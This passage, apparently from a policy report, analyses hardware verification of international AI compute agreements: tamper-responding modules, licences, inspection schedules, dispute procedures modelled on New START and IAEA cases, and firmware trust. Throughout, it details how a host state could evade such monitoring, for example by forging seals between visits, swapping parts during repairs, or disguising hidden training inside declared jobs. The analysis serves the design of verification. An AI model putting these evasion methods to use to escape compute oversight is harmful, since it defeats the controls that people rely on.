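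If the modules destroy the accelerators after a break-in, the state must first find a way past the modules. Petrie and Aarne expect it could assign thousands of experts to the problem. It could also practise on some racks before trying the rest. Even if its method ruined 90% of the accelerators, the state would have 72,000 left. At 10^15 operations a second each and 40% utilisation, these could perform 10^25 operations in about four days.

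A state willing to break the rules openly may not need to tamper with any module. Aarne and Petrie concede that if only some data centres have enforcing modules, such a state would move its work to accelerators without them. If every accelerator has a module, a state that makes its own chips can produce new ones without it. That takes time, so enforcement only delays an open violator, which gives the other states a chance to react.

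Enforcement can also put compliant states at a disadvantage. If one state secretly finds a flaw that unlocks its own accelerators, the modules still restrict its rivals. If changing the rules requires every state's signature, the cheater can keep those restrictions in place by refusing to sign. Under an agreement based on reporting, rivals who discovered the cheating could drop the limits the same day.

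Aarne and Petrie compare the two kinds of agreement with a simple model of a race between two blocs. Here is a stripped-down version with assumed values. Each bloc values the current balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe at 0. The bloc that breaks the agreement first has a 75% chance of winning, unless the race ends in catastrophe, which has probability c. Breaking the agreement is then worth

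0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − c) = 1.125 × (1 − c).

This is less than 1, the value of staying in, when c is above about 11%. Aarne and Petrie get about 10% from their own version. If the first to break the agreement had only a 65% chance of winning, breaking it would be worth at most 0.975, so neither bloc would gain from it even if the race were perfectly safe.

The size of the head start therefore matters a great deal. Aarne and Petrie think reporting usually keeps it smaller, because the other side can respond immediately. They make an exception if a few hours of unrestricted computing could give a state a decisive advantage, since any response would come too late. In 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible. A government that did would have a much better reason to accept automatic shutdown.

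### How often the alarm would be false

Real attacks would probably be rare, so even a good sensor would produce mostly false alarms. If each of the 10,000 racks has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a year, that gives 100 false alarms. A destructive response to them would ruin 7,200 working accelerators.

Now suppose that someone really attacks one rack in 10,000 each year, and the sensors detect 95% of attacks. The expected number of real alarms is 0.95, so the share of alarms that are real is

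0.95 / (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell about a hundredfold, to roughly one rack in 10,000 a year.

Losing 7,200 accelerators a year would be a loss of 1% of the total. Over four years, the loss would reach about 4%, less than the 5% extra cost that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept to satisfy regulations. The host might find the political consequences harder to accept, since almost every loss would punish it for something it hadn't done. With key erasure, the same 100 false alarms would require about two inspection visits a week but destroy no accelerators.

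The share of real alarms rises sharply if the host begins a large breakout. If it attacked 1,000 racks, the sensors would detect about 950 attacks. The other 9,000 racks would produce only 90 false alarms in the year, so about 91% of alarms would be real. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Hundreds in a day mean that something serious has happened, though the cause might be an earthquake or a failed cooling system.

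### A shutdown that someone else can trigger

A rival could also trigger the alarms on purpose. Petrie and Aarne want sensors for voltage, temperature and sudden changes in temperature, since attackers manipulate all of these. A saboteur who damaged a site's cooling or power supply might therefore set off the alarms in every rack at once. If the response to tampering is destructive, a fault that would normally stop work for a few hours could wipe out the data centre.

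Someone could also hide a trigger in the module. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state involved in the design might add a secret signal or a timer that stops its rival's accelerators. The state might instead introduce small errors that slow the rival's research, as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iranian centrifuges. Separate tamper circuits rule out a trigger sent over the network, but they don't rule out a timer added at the factory or someone drilling into the module.

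Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties guard against hidden functions by using identical, simple devices that everyone has vetted. This is easier if the devices can't shut anything down, because a device that only copies traffic has no capacitor to discharge or data path to close.

A rival can stop accelerators without breaking into anything by refusing to renew their licences. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, all the accelerators would stop permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several countries and requiring several parties to cooperate to use a key. These measures protect against loss and theft of the keys, but not against a signatory that deliberately withholds renewals.

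That temptation would be strongest in a crisis. A government that depends on its accelerators for intelligence or defence would be reluctant to need a rival's signature to run them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers remote disablement politically speculative for this reason, and recommends aiming for tamper evidence, as nuclear inspectors do, rather than perfect tamper-proofing.

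The idea is still popular among treaty designers, and four of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares include kill switches. The paper also describes a cruder last resort of gathering the accelerators in monitored buildings and cutting the power to a whole building from one point. This needs no special hardware, and a mistake wastes only some time. But a state that had expelled the inspectors could turn the power back on.

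### Making a shutdown easier to accept

One reply to these objections is to start with a mild response and escalate only if the host doesn't cooperate. A single alarm might lead to an inspection, and the accelerators might be slowed if the host refuses it. Petrie and colleagues also propose a baseline of computing that no one can take away, such as small clusters with slow outside connections, or running models that the parties have already approved. The host would then never lose all its computing, but the parties couldn't force it to install a repair if someone found a loophole in the baseline.

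Longer licences protect an honest host from a broken connection or a diplomatic quarrel, but they give a cheater more time. A site with 10,000 accelerators, running at the same rate as in the breakout example, could perform about 10^25 operations before a 30-day licence ran out, and about 10^24 before a three-day one did. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

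Petrie and Aarne note that a host could secretly save up its allowance by leaving accelerators idle if the licence counts operations or clock cycles instead of days. The parties could require usage reports to prevent this.

The number of signatures required matters even more. Suppose five states can sign licences, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing in a given year. If a licence needs all five signatures, there is about a 41% chance that at least one state will block it. If any one signature is enough, the licence is blocked only if all five refuse, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. Aarne and Petrie suggest the one-signature rule to protect against abuse. A host in the group could then always authorise itself, so the others couldn't stop it without its consent.

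A host-held override would have a similar effect, but everyone would know about it. The host could have a switch that keeps its accelerators running after an alarm or an expired licence, but using it would erase the module's signing keys and stop its "all OK" signal. The host could keep working through a crisis but couldn't pretend to still be under the agreement. This gives up the binding promise in exchange for an immediate public warning. It works only if the module's response is reversible, since no switch can restore an accelerator that the module has already destroyed.

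More sensors can reduce false alarms, depending on how the module combines them. The figures below assume that one of 10,000 racks is attacked each year, and that each rack has independent sensors, each with a 1% yearly false-alarm rate and a 95% chance of detecting an attack.

| Rule for responding | False alarms a year | Attacks detected | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 95% | 0.9% |
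| Any one of three | about 297 | 99.99% | 0.3% |
| Any two of three | about 3 | 99.3% | 25% |

Petrie and Aarne want many sensors that can each trigger the response alone, so that an attacker can't avoid it by disabling one part. The table shows that this nearly triples the number of false alarms. Requiring two sensors to agree produces far fewer, but an attacker then has to defeat only two of the three. The sensors also have to be independent, and a heatwave or power surge could affect them all. A sensible compromise would be to let any one sensor report a problem but require two to agree before anything shuts down.

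### Matching the response to the commitment

For an agreement about past use, such as reporting how much computing went into each model, the module needs a log, an "all OK" signal and key erasure. The host keeps its accelerators after a false alarm, and its rivals have no shutdown mechanism to trigger. This is the most realistic choice for a first agreement between great powers. The original flexHEG concept relied on rules that the devices enforced automatically, but by 2025 Petrie and colleagues had come to think that early versions would probably do better with verification and perhaps some voluntary commitments.

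A temporary promise, such as a pause on large training runs, needs either short licences or a commitment that the host's own modules enforce until a fixed date. Petrie and colleagues suggest that states renew such commitments well before they expire. If states renew twelve-month commitments every six months, a state that stops renewing gives the others at least six months' warning, unless it can defeat its modules sooner.

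Permanent disablement makes most sense for accelerators that inspectors can't reach and whose owner may not fear punishment, such as stolen ones. No one could investigate an alarm, and a thief isn't entitled to protection from false alarms.

Accelerators that a government reports as missing are a harder case, because the government may have moved them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie suggest refusing to renew their licences, which would stop the accelerators without anyone having to find them. The other states would still want proof that nobody had secretly issued new licences. A signed licence shows that someone issued it, but Petrie and colleagues note that proving no such licence exists is much harder.

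## Custody, inspections and disputes

If a module only reports tampering, the parties still have to work out what happened. Their chances of doing so depend on who has handled the module since it left the factory, what records those people kept, and whether the host allows inspections. Rival states have faced the same problem over missiles and centrifuges, with mixed results.

### One module from factory to scrap

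Suppose a host has 10,000 sealed enclosures, each containing four accelerators and a module. The host, the verifier and a third state take part. The table follows one module through its life, and its last column shows how much of each step the AI proposals specify. Where the proposals leave gaps, the table gives the simplest arrangement in which no party has to rely on another's records.

| Step | Who is present | Who holds the module | Record | In AI proposals |
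|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Factory staff and one person from each bloc | Factory | Serial number, public key, test results | Mostly specified |
| Random selection | All parties | Factory | List of modules and destinations | Specified, except how to draw |
| Shipping | Carrier, perhaps with escorts | Carrier | Signed handovers, photographs of packaging | Packaging only |
| Installation | Host's technicians and all parties' inspectors | Host | Cable plan, serial numbers of module and accelerators | Open |
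| Sealing | The same people | Host | Each party's own record of its own seals | Partly specified |
| Operation | Host's staff, with guards or cameras | Host | Entry log, power log, status signals | Mostly specified |
| Repair | Technicians and all parties' inspectors | Host, with removed parts in a joint store | Photographs, part numbers, new seals | Mostly open |
| Removal | All parties | Trusted facility | Signed proof of destruction | Destination only |

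Aarne and Petrie have worked out the early steps in most detail. Background checks would look for factory staff with ties to intelligence agencies. Chips from each production line would be randomly assigned to different testing sites, so a saboteur couldn't steer an altered batch to a complicit tester. The parties would also reward outside teams, including intelligence agencies, for finding ways to corrupt the production process.

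Whoever controls the random draw controls which modules reach which data centre, and Aarne and Petrie don't say how to conduct the draw. The joint coin flip from the tap design would work too. Shipping 10,500 modules for 10,000 enclosures would allow a further draw on arrival, so that nobody along the route knows where a given module will end up. Any module that arrives in damaged packaging could go to a laboratory instead of an enclosure.

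Installation is the largest gap. Even a module that works as designed is useless on the wrong cable. Cankaya assumes the system is installed correctly and leaves the setup procedure out of scope, but notes that a full design has to secure every stage of the equipment's life. At a minimum, inspectors would have to trace the cables and record which accelerators each module monitors. Every later inspection would compare the enclosure with that record.

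Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, a registry would then record each module's owner and, ideally, its location. Random visits would confirm that the registered owner still controls the module. The registry would also cover data centres, chip factories, some chipmaking machines, and powerful accelerators that have no module, to stop a host from building up an unmonitored stock elsewhere.

A discarded module is still worth stealing, because its parts could help someone build a convincing fake. Aarne and Petrie would send failed modules to a trusted facility for destruction. New START, the US-Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons in force from 2011 to 2026, had stricter rules. A state that burned out a missile's solid-fuel motor also had to pierce the casing or cut it in two, and it normally left the remains in the open for 60 days, where the other side could see them by satellite. Satellites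 can't see a shredded chip, so witnesses from each party would have to watch the destruction.

The host has its own reason to want the module destroyed, since the module may contain traces of the host's data. Cankaya describes a way to prove that a machine's memory has been wiped, by filling it completely with random data, then requesting random pieces of that data and timing the answers. For a whole group of servers, this takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. A module would be quicker, but the test requires knowing its true memory capacity, which a dishonest builder could understate. The host would be safer insisting that the module never leave the premises intact.

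### Cameras, fixed visits and surprise visits

Cankaya's design relies on constant monitoring of the building and random inspections of the equipment inside. Inspectors would also confirm that each device they checked came from the state that supposedly made it. Aarne and Petrie regard tamper-resistant cameras as a more scalable supplement to visits, provided the pictures reveal nothing about the host's computing.

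Cameras cover every enclosure at once, but they can't see inside the enclosures, and somebody has to notice the important minute in months of footage. They also depend on conditions in the host's building, where a power cut can shut them off or a misplaced ladder can block their view.

Inspectors can look inside, but only at a sample. Suppose the host has altered 50 of its 10,000 enclosures and inspectors examine 300 at random. They miss all 50 with a probability of

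(9,700/10,000) × (9,699/9,999) × … × (9,651/9,951) ≈ 22%.

They therefore have about a 78% chance of finding at least one. If the alterations stay in place, the chance rises to 95% after two rounds and 99% after three.

This assumes that inspectors recognise every alteration they examine. If they recognise half, the figures are 53%, 78% and 90%. If the host has altered only five enclosures, even perfect inspectors have a 14% chance of finding at least one per round, and would need about 15 rounds to reach 90%.

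The timing of visits matters only if the host can undo its tampering. Visits on fixed dates are enough to catch a host that can't repair or replace a broken seal, because the seal will still be broken when inspectors arrive. A host that can forge seals could alter enclosures the day after a visit and restore them before the next. The figures below assume that the host alters 50 enclosures for 60 days and then restores them perfectly, and that inspectors examine 1,200 enclosures a year.

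| Schedule | Chance of catching the host |
|---|---|
| 300 on known dates every three months | 0% |
| 300 at a time, on unpredictable dates averaging four a year | 40% |
| Three or four every day, chosen at random | 63% |

Daily checks work best because they never leave the host a long gap between inspections. But they require inspectors to live near the site, which a host may resent more than an occasional visiting team. Visits on a fixed schedule would still be useful for routine work such as replacing batteries and testing sensors.

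New START shows how to organise a surprise visit on a rival's territory. Inspectors flew to an agreed airport and had up to four hours to name the base they wanted to see. Within an hour of that deadline, the host had to stop moving anything the inspectors might want to examine, and it had to get them to the base within 24 hours of their naming it. The host could cover the warheads, as long as the inspectors could still count them. In a data centre, the host could similarly halt all repairs and removals when inspectors named a row of racks, and cover any labels it wanted to keep secret.

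Under New START, each side could check the warheads on no more than ten missiles a year. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the host declared the number of warheads on every missile at the chosen base, and the inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. If a tenth of all missiles had carried undeclared warheads, ten random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding one. The State Department thought the risk of detection could deter false declarations, and AI proposals assume the same about a covert adversary.

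### What repairs do to the schedule

At the failure rate used earlier for enclosures, a tray of four accelerators has a fault about once every 17 months, so 10,000 trays would have around 7,000 faults a year. If technicians could fix three quarters of these with a restart, they would still have to open about 1,750 enclosures a year, or nearly five a day. That is more than the 1,200 that inspectors examine in four rounds of 300.

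If each opening takes two hours and requires an inspector from each of the three parties, repairs would take 10,500 hours of inspectors' time a year, or about six full-time jobs. If every fault required an opening, repairs would take 24 full-time jobs. These figures are rough because neither Cankaya nor Aarne and Petrie estimate how often modules or accelerators would need repair under an agreement.

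Repairs also give the host a good opportunity to swap parts. It could alter 50 enclosures by tampering with fewer than 3% of the year's repairs. A replacement part could contain added components, and a part removed as broken could be a working accelerator that the host diverts to a secret site. Inspectors could reduce both risks by choosing each replacement at random from a jointly sealed store and locking the removed part in another.

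Doing all repairs on one day a week would make them much easier to supervise. A broken tray would wait three and a half days on average. Over 1,750 repairs, that comes to about 6,100 lost tray-days out of 3.65 million, or 0.17% of the host's capacity. Most hosts could probably accept that loss.

The inspectors should then re-examine a random 10% of the repaired enclosures, or 175 a year, without warning. This would give them over a 99% chance of catching a host that had used 50 repairs to make alterations, or about 92% if they recognised only half of the alterations. It is far more efficient than the general sample, though it won't catch alterations that the host makes at other times.

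In an emergency, such as coolant leaking onto live equipment, technicians will open the enclosure without waiting for inspectors. New START let a state temporarily exempt a base from inspection in exceptional circumstances, such as a natural disaster, if it notified the other side and explained why. A data centre could have a similar exemption, after which inspectors would treat every affected enclosure as new and examine it fully before resealing it.

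### Why a broken seal doesn't identify a culprit

Inspectors will eventually find a mismatch, and the mismatch alone won't show whether it came from cheating, a stray bit-flip or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. Accepting every excuse would weaken deterrence, but treating every fault as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

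Some findings are easier to explain than others.

| Finding | Accident or bug | Malice | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken seal | Heat, vibration or a careless technician | The host opened the enclosure, or the verifier broke its own seal | Camera footage, power log, the inside of the enclosure |
| Record doesn't match its hash | Bit-flip or failed disk | The host changed the record | Backups, attempted repair of the record |
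| Rerun gives a different answer | Software bug or wrongly logged setting | The host lied about the job | Reruns with other settings |
| Status signal stops | Power or network fault | Someone disconnected the module | The module's log and those of its neighbours |

A record that fails its hash check can sometimes be recovered. In the tap design, one hash covers about 30,000 bytes of traffic, or 240,000 bits. If a single bit has flipped in storage, a computer can reverse each bit in turn and recalculate the hash each time, which should take under a minute. A match proves what the original record contained, whoever caused the error, because finding other data with the same hash isn't practical. If thousands of bits are missing, there are too many combinations to try and the host needs a backup.

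Reruns can also be ambiguous when they eventually succeed. If a rerun with a different batch size gives exactly the recorded answer, the host logged the wrong batch size. That could be a bug, or the host could have added an undeclared request to the batch. One such error means little, but hundreds in the same direction would be hard to explain innocently.

Cankaya wants the parties to test the system before relying on it and identify its typical false alarms and their causes. Suppose a trial shows that about four of a site's seals break accidentally each month. If the breaks are independent, ten or more would occur by chance in 0.8% of months, or about once in ten years. The parties could agree in advance to investigate more widely if ten or more seals break in a month.

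A host could open five enclosures a month without exceeding such a threshold, so inspectors would still have to look inside every enclosure with a broken seal. The host might also break seals during the trial to make the normal rate look higher. In a two-way agreement, each state could guard against this by comparing the two countries' results. Identical seals in similar buildings should break at similar rates, and a large difference would need an explanation.

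### A dispute procedure with deadlines

Cankaya says the parties must agree on a procedure that escalates disclosure in steps and reliably ends by attributing the problem to error or malice. He treats the details as out of scope and asks experts how lessons from nuclear, chemical and biological verification might apply. Other proposals don't specify such a procedure either. Aarne and Petrie focus on detection and assume that retaliation will deter violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers among ten methods, but leaves the handling of violations to later research. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) concludes that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

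The parts for a procedure do exist, and the parties could combine them as follows. The deadlines are only illustrative.

1. **Within an hour:** The host stops work on the enclosure and photographs it while inspectors watch. Each party keeps a copy. New START handled unresolved questions about an object in the same way.
2. **Within a day:** Other inspectors repeat the check with different equipment. If the problem disappears, they count it towards the agreed error rate.
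3. **Within three days:** The parties replace the module with a randomly chosen spare and seal the original in a container. Monitoring resumes, and the accelerators can go back to work.
4. **Within 30 days:** A laboratory examines the original module while every party watches.
5. **During the same 30 days:** The host discloses more in stages. It starts with the enclosure's power and entry logs, then gives the audit facility all of the enclosure's records since the last clean inspection. If questions remain, it does the same for other enclosures that the same technicians repaired.
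6. **Within 60 days:** A joint commission rules that the cause was a fault, a violation or unknown.

The laboratory step is easiest for optical parts, which contain no logic or memory and should be quick to swap. A processor that has handled the host's traffic is harder to examine, because the host won't let it go to the verifier's laboratory and the verifier won't trust an examination by the host alone. They could examine it together in a guarded room at the data centre, but the most powerful microscopes may not fit there.

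A dishonest verifier could also start disputes to extract secrets. The answers in step 5 should therefore count towards the same limit on leaks as ordinary audits and faults, and the agreement could cap the number of wider disclosures each year.

Deadlines matter because the accelerators can keep working while diplomats argue. If monitoring has failed on N accelerators, each performing 10^15 operations a second, they need

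10^24 / (N × 10^15) seconds

to reach the strict training limit of 10^24 operations.

| Enclosures affected | Accelerators | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 8 years |
| 50 | 200 | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 2.9 days |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | 7 hours |

A three-day deadline for restoring monitoring is therefore very safe for one enclosure but too long for 1,000. The deadline should be shorter when more enclosures are affected, and if a whole site is affected, the host may have to switch off the accelerators until monitoring resumes. The laboratory can take longer because the replacement module is already recording.

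The procedure also needs a rule for cases that nobody can explain. Without accusing the host of anything, the commission could assume that the unmonitored accelerators had worked at full speed on forbidden training and deduct that amount of computation from the host's allowance. For four accelerators over three days, the deduction would be about 10^21 operations, or 0.1% of a 10^24 limit. This would hardly affect an honest host, but dragging out a dispute over thousands of accelerators would quickly use up a host's allowance.

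### When the host stops cooperating

Article XII of the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (New START) created a standing body for disputes, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. Article VIII required each side to take steps, such as giving advance notice, when its actions might look suspicious. According to *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the American Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, the commission could resolve questions about compliance and make technical changes to the treaty's procedures. It had to meet at least twice a year unless both sides agreed otherwise, and it worked in confidence. Earlier missile treaties had similar commissions.

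An AI agreement could copy most of this. Confidential meetings would let a host admit an embarrassing fault without making it public, and the power to change procedures would help as hardware changes. But the commission could not make either side attend. The State Department reports that Russia failed to allow inspections or hold commission meetings from 2022. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending the treaty and stopped sending notifications the same day, although the treaty required three months' notice even for withdrawal. The United States proposed an emergency meeting in March, which Russia rejected. The United States responded by withholding its own data.

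Inspections had supplied details that satellites and other national intelligence could not. Without inspections, the State Department still had high confidence that Russia did not go far above the treaty's limits in 2024. However, it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and thought Russia might have slightly exceeded it for part of the year.

AI verifiers would have less backup evidence. Harack and colleagues point out that states can't reliably learn in detail what their rivals are computing, so watching from outside has limited use. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for unexplained buildings and for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour. Such clues could expose a secret data centre, but verifiers would learn little from them about what a known one was doing after the inspectors left.

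New START expired in February 2026 (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026), and nothing has replaced it. Its expiry left the United States and Russia without a bilateral limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two countries were not holding talks on a new limit.

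In February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out voluntary monitoring measures under its 2015 nuclear deal, according to *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Iran and the IAEA agreed that the agency's equipment would keep recording during the dispute and that the data would stay in Iran under seal. Inspectors could service the equipment every three months and would recover the data if Iran returned to the deal.

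In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data. The agency installed replacement cameras there in December, but could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

A year later, Iran went further by having IAEA cameras removed. Gambrell (2022), in *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*, reported that the IAEA's board censured Iran on 8 June 2022 for failing to explain nuclear material at three undeclared sites. In a letter dated the same day, Iran told the agency that it would remove the 27 cameras that went beyond its basic obligations. Inspectors took down the first ones the next day and sealed them in storage with their data. The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog* (2022) reported that "40-something" cameras stayed in place. The timing doesn't prove that the censure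 caused the removal, but a commission that rules against a host should expect that the host might retaliate against the monitoring.

The IAEA estimated that it had three to four weeks to put the equipment back. After a short gap, it might still have been able to check Iran's declarations against the recordings. A longer gap would require much more stringent inspections.

One advantage of network taps is that the verifier would receive the hashes as the host works, so a host that expelled the inspectors couldn't rewrite its earlier records, although it could refuse to produce them. Cankaya hasn't settled whether the equipment that receives the hashes should be near the host's site, or how to stop the host from dropping some hashes on the way. He suggests that the taps could regularly sign a summary of all their hashes so far, which would expose any that were missing.

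The verifier would also have much less time than the IAEA. A host with 40,000 unmonitored accelerators could reach 10^24 operations in seven hours, long before any commission could meet. If the host later let the modules back in, they would not show what the accelerators had done in the meantime.

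## What still depends on the accelerator's own firmware

Even when a host keeps every module in place, some of the evidence comes from inside the accelerator, where the vendor's firmware runs. If a module passes on the chip's own readings, those readings are only as reliable as that firmware. Modules can avoid this problem by taking their own measurements, but they can measure only what reaches them.

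The table compares an interlock on every accelerator, network taps with an audit facility, and a sealed enclosure with tamper sensors but no module that handles data. Each cell shows whether the verifier has to trust the vendor's firmware, assuming the devices work and nobody has bypassed them.

| Claim | Interlock | Network taps and audit facility | Sealed enclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chips are connected | No | No for links across the boundary; can't see links inside it | No, if inspectors trace the cables before closing it |
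| How much data moved | No | No for traffic across the boundary | Can't show this |
| How many operations the chips did | No for an upper limit; yes for a count from the chip's counters | No for declared jobs that the facility reruns; can't count others | No for an upper limit based on the number of chips |
| Which model ran | No if reruns confirm the data it handled; yes if it relies on memory reads | No if reruns match | Can't show this |
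| Nothing else ran | Yes, unless other tests account for the chip's time and memory | Yes, with the same exception | Can't show this |
| The chip is disabled | No if the module blocks its data; yes if the chip has to lock itself | Can only cut the connection | No if the enclosure destroys the chip; yes if the chip has to lock itself |

The external designs therefore do well on claims about what crosses a wire and badly on claims about what a chip did in between.

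A "no" in the table can still leave some reliance on the vendor. For example, the upper limit on operations depends on the chips' peak speed, which the vendor publishes. Baker and colleagues warn that an untrusted designer could misstate this speed, and suggest comparing new chips with familiar ones. For more precision, the verifier could strip down a sample to work out how many operations the circuits can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

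### How firmware affects the evidence

Performance counters tally events inside the chip, such as arithmetic operations. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, a host with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.

Memory reads over PCIe can also be forged. Petrie and Aarne call for research into how much a host could gain from false reads if the module still saw the true network traffic, since the false memory would have to be consistent with that traffic. For example, a host secretly training a model while claiming to answer queries would have to invent a memory state that explained every batch of gradients its accelerators exchanged. Even when the chip is honest, the module may be unable to reproduce a result that depends on internal state it can't read.

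The chip will normally accept any firmware version that the vendor has signed, so inspecting the firmware once isn't enough. Rollback protection makes a chip refuse versions numbered below a stored minimum, but it doesn't stop new ones. An attacker who has the chip may not even need a signature. In the most common physical attack that Petrie and Aarne describe, the attacker replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature. If the chip isn't protected against this, the check can wrongly pass.

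Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that approved firmware has been running throughout. A counter in the chip could advance on every clock tick that passes without properly signed firmware, but the vendor would have to build it. An electricity meter needs no help from the vendor, though it shows only that the chip has run continuously. They also think it may be possible to transfer the authority to approve firmware from the vendor to a verifier. That would prevent surprise updates but wouldn't reveal flaws already in the silicon.

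Encrypted links between accelerators create a different dependence, since a module can't read the traffic without the keys. Baker and colleagues propose that the host disclose the keys only to chips it supervises, which requires hardware that allows the keys to be exported.

A verifier that can read the traffic between accelerators still has to interpret it. Cankaya notes that accelerators mostly send each other blocks of numbers, which mean little without a record of the text the accelerators were processing. The verifier also needs to know what the chip's instructions do. Baker and colleagues propose rerunning a random sample of instructions to check that they work as the vendor describes.

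Disabling the chip itself depends as much on the vendor's chip design as on its firmware, since only the vendor can build in antifuses or licence checks. An interlock can block the accelerator's data instead, but the chip would work again if someone removed it from the enclosure and connected it to something else.

### What the boundary hides

Interlocks and taps record traffic for themselves, but neither can see work that starts and finishes inside its boundary.

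A host could use half of a cluster for a declared chatbot and secretly train another model on the rest. The training data could arrive disguised as customers' files, and the new weights could stay in memory or on disks for months without crossing the boundary. The host could benefit from the model without exporting it, by running it inside and smuggling out a few short answers.

A tap around the whole building would miss all the gradients that this training run sent from chip to chip. Interlocks on every accelerator would detect them, unless the host disguised them as part of the declared job. Without those exchanges, each chip would have to work alone, and at 10^15 operations a second, one chip would need about 32 years to reach 10^24 operations. This is the strongest technical argument for putting a module beside every accelerator.

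Interlocks and taps also miss anything that leaves by radio, sound or the power cable, so both depend on shielding and separate sensors.

### Rerunning jobs on other hardware

Recomputation needs no readings from the accelerator, because the audit facility reruns the declared program and compares its own output with the recorded one. But a match shows only that the declared program produces that output. Baker and colleagues describe a fake training program that overwrites the model with finished weights hidden in the training data. The audit facility would run the same program, copy the same weights and get a match. The host could have trained those weights earlier on forbidden data or with far more computing than it declared.

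To prevent this, the verifier could require every program to have the structure of ordinary training, in which each step changes the weights by a simple function of the gradients. It could also require random starting weights and randomly ordered training data, so the host couldn't arrange the data to produce a chosen result. A random order isn't possible when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning. Baker and colleagues also note that researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

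A host might also join pieces of different training runs and present them as a single run. Only the joins would fail a rerun, and a random sample would probably miss them. The verifier would need a test that takes little enough compute to apply to every piece.

During inference, two slightly different models can give the same short answer. To help tell them apart, Cankaya suggests also recording a hash or a compressed version of the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer.

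The audit facility's own hardware can reintroduce the need to trust the chip vendor. If the verifier reruns jobs on the same kind of accelerator as the host's, a factory backdoor could affect both. Baker and colleagues propose that the host convert its code to run on the verifier's hardware as well. The verifier could also compare the chip's behaviour with a theoretical model, or emulate the chip on a small scale. Cankaya's bit-exact emulator would make emulation much more useful as a check, because any difference would then need an explanation.

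Engineers have begun to try recomputation on data-centre machines. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a pilot the firm is building with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200s. The pilot uses DiFR, a statistical method for checking inference when a rerun doesn't match exactly. Amodo also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification methods on H100 servers. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones.

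### Checking that the declared jobs fill the time

Reruns can confirm declared jobs, but the verifier also wants to know whether those jobs account for all the computing the accelerators did. An external power meter doesn't rely on the chip's reports, but its readings are hard to convert into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues report that a chip may achieve from less than 1% to around 90% of its peak speed, depending on the job, hardware and software.

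One of their methods is to calculate how long the declared jobs should have taken:

time accounted for = declared operations / (combined peak speed × best achievable utilisation).

Suppose 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, are busy for 30 days. Reruns confirm declared jobs that total 10^25 operations. If the verifier thinks 40% is the best achievable utilisation, the jobs should have taken about 29 days, which leaves only about one day unexplained.

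But if the host has secretly found a way to reach 50%, the jobs took only 23 days. In the other seven days, the host could have performed about 3 × 10^24 hidden operations, three times the strictest proposed limit on training, while the power meters showed only that the chips were busy all month.

The verifier could be cautious and assume 50%, but then an honest host that ran at 40% would seem to have nearly a quarter of its time unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest also checking the pattern of power use, since a software improvement this large might change it. Classifiers that researchers have already tested on power readings could help.

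A host could also exaggerate its declared work to cover the hidden work. It might claim to have run one job several times, or submit a program with unnecessary calculations that it never performed. The verifier can look for duplicate jobs fairly easily, but unnecessary calculations are harder to recognise.

### Giving the chip a timed puzzle

To detect undeclared work, *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* uses four kinds of test, and considers them even for cases where both the server and the GPU may be dishonest:

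- **Search:** The GPU tries many inputs until it finds one whose hash is below a target. This keeps thousands of parallel threads and much of the memory busy.
- **Sequence:** Each step needs the previous answer, so adding processors doesn't make the calculation faster.
- **Matrix multiplication:** The GPU multiplies large matrices, which is the main operation in AI models. The verifier can check the answer cheaply.
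- **Memory:** The GPU hashes data that should be in its own memory. This takes longer if the data is somewhere else.

In each round of the timing tests, the verifier adds fresh random values to a puzzle, sends it and starts a clock. The GPU returns a hash of its answer. After many rounds, the verifier calculates the average time, T. The GPU passes if

T ≤ 1/λ,

where λ is the lowest acceptable number of rounds per second. Suppose an otherwise idle GPU takes one second a round and the verifier allows 1.1 seconds. A hidden job that used a fifth of the GPU would slow each round to about 1.25 seconds, and the GPU would fail.

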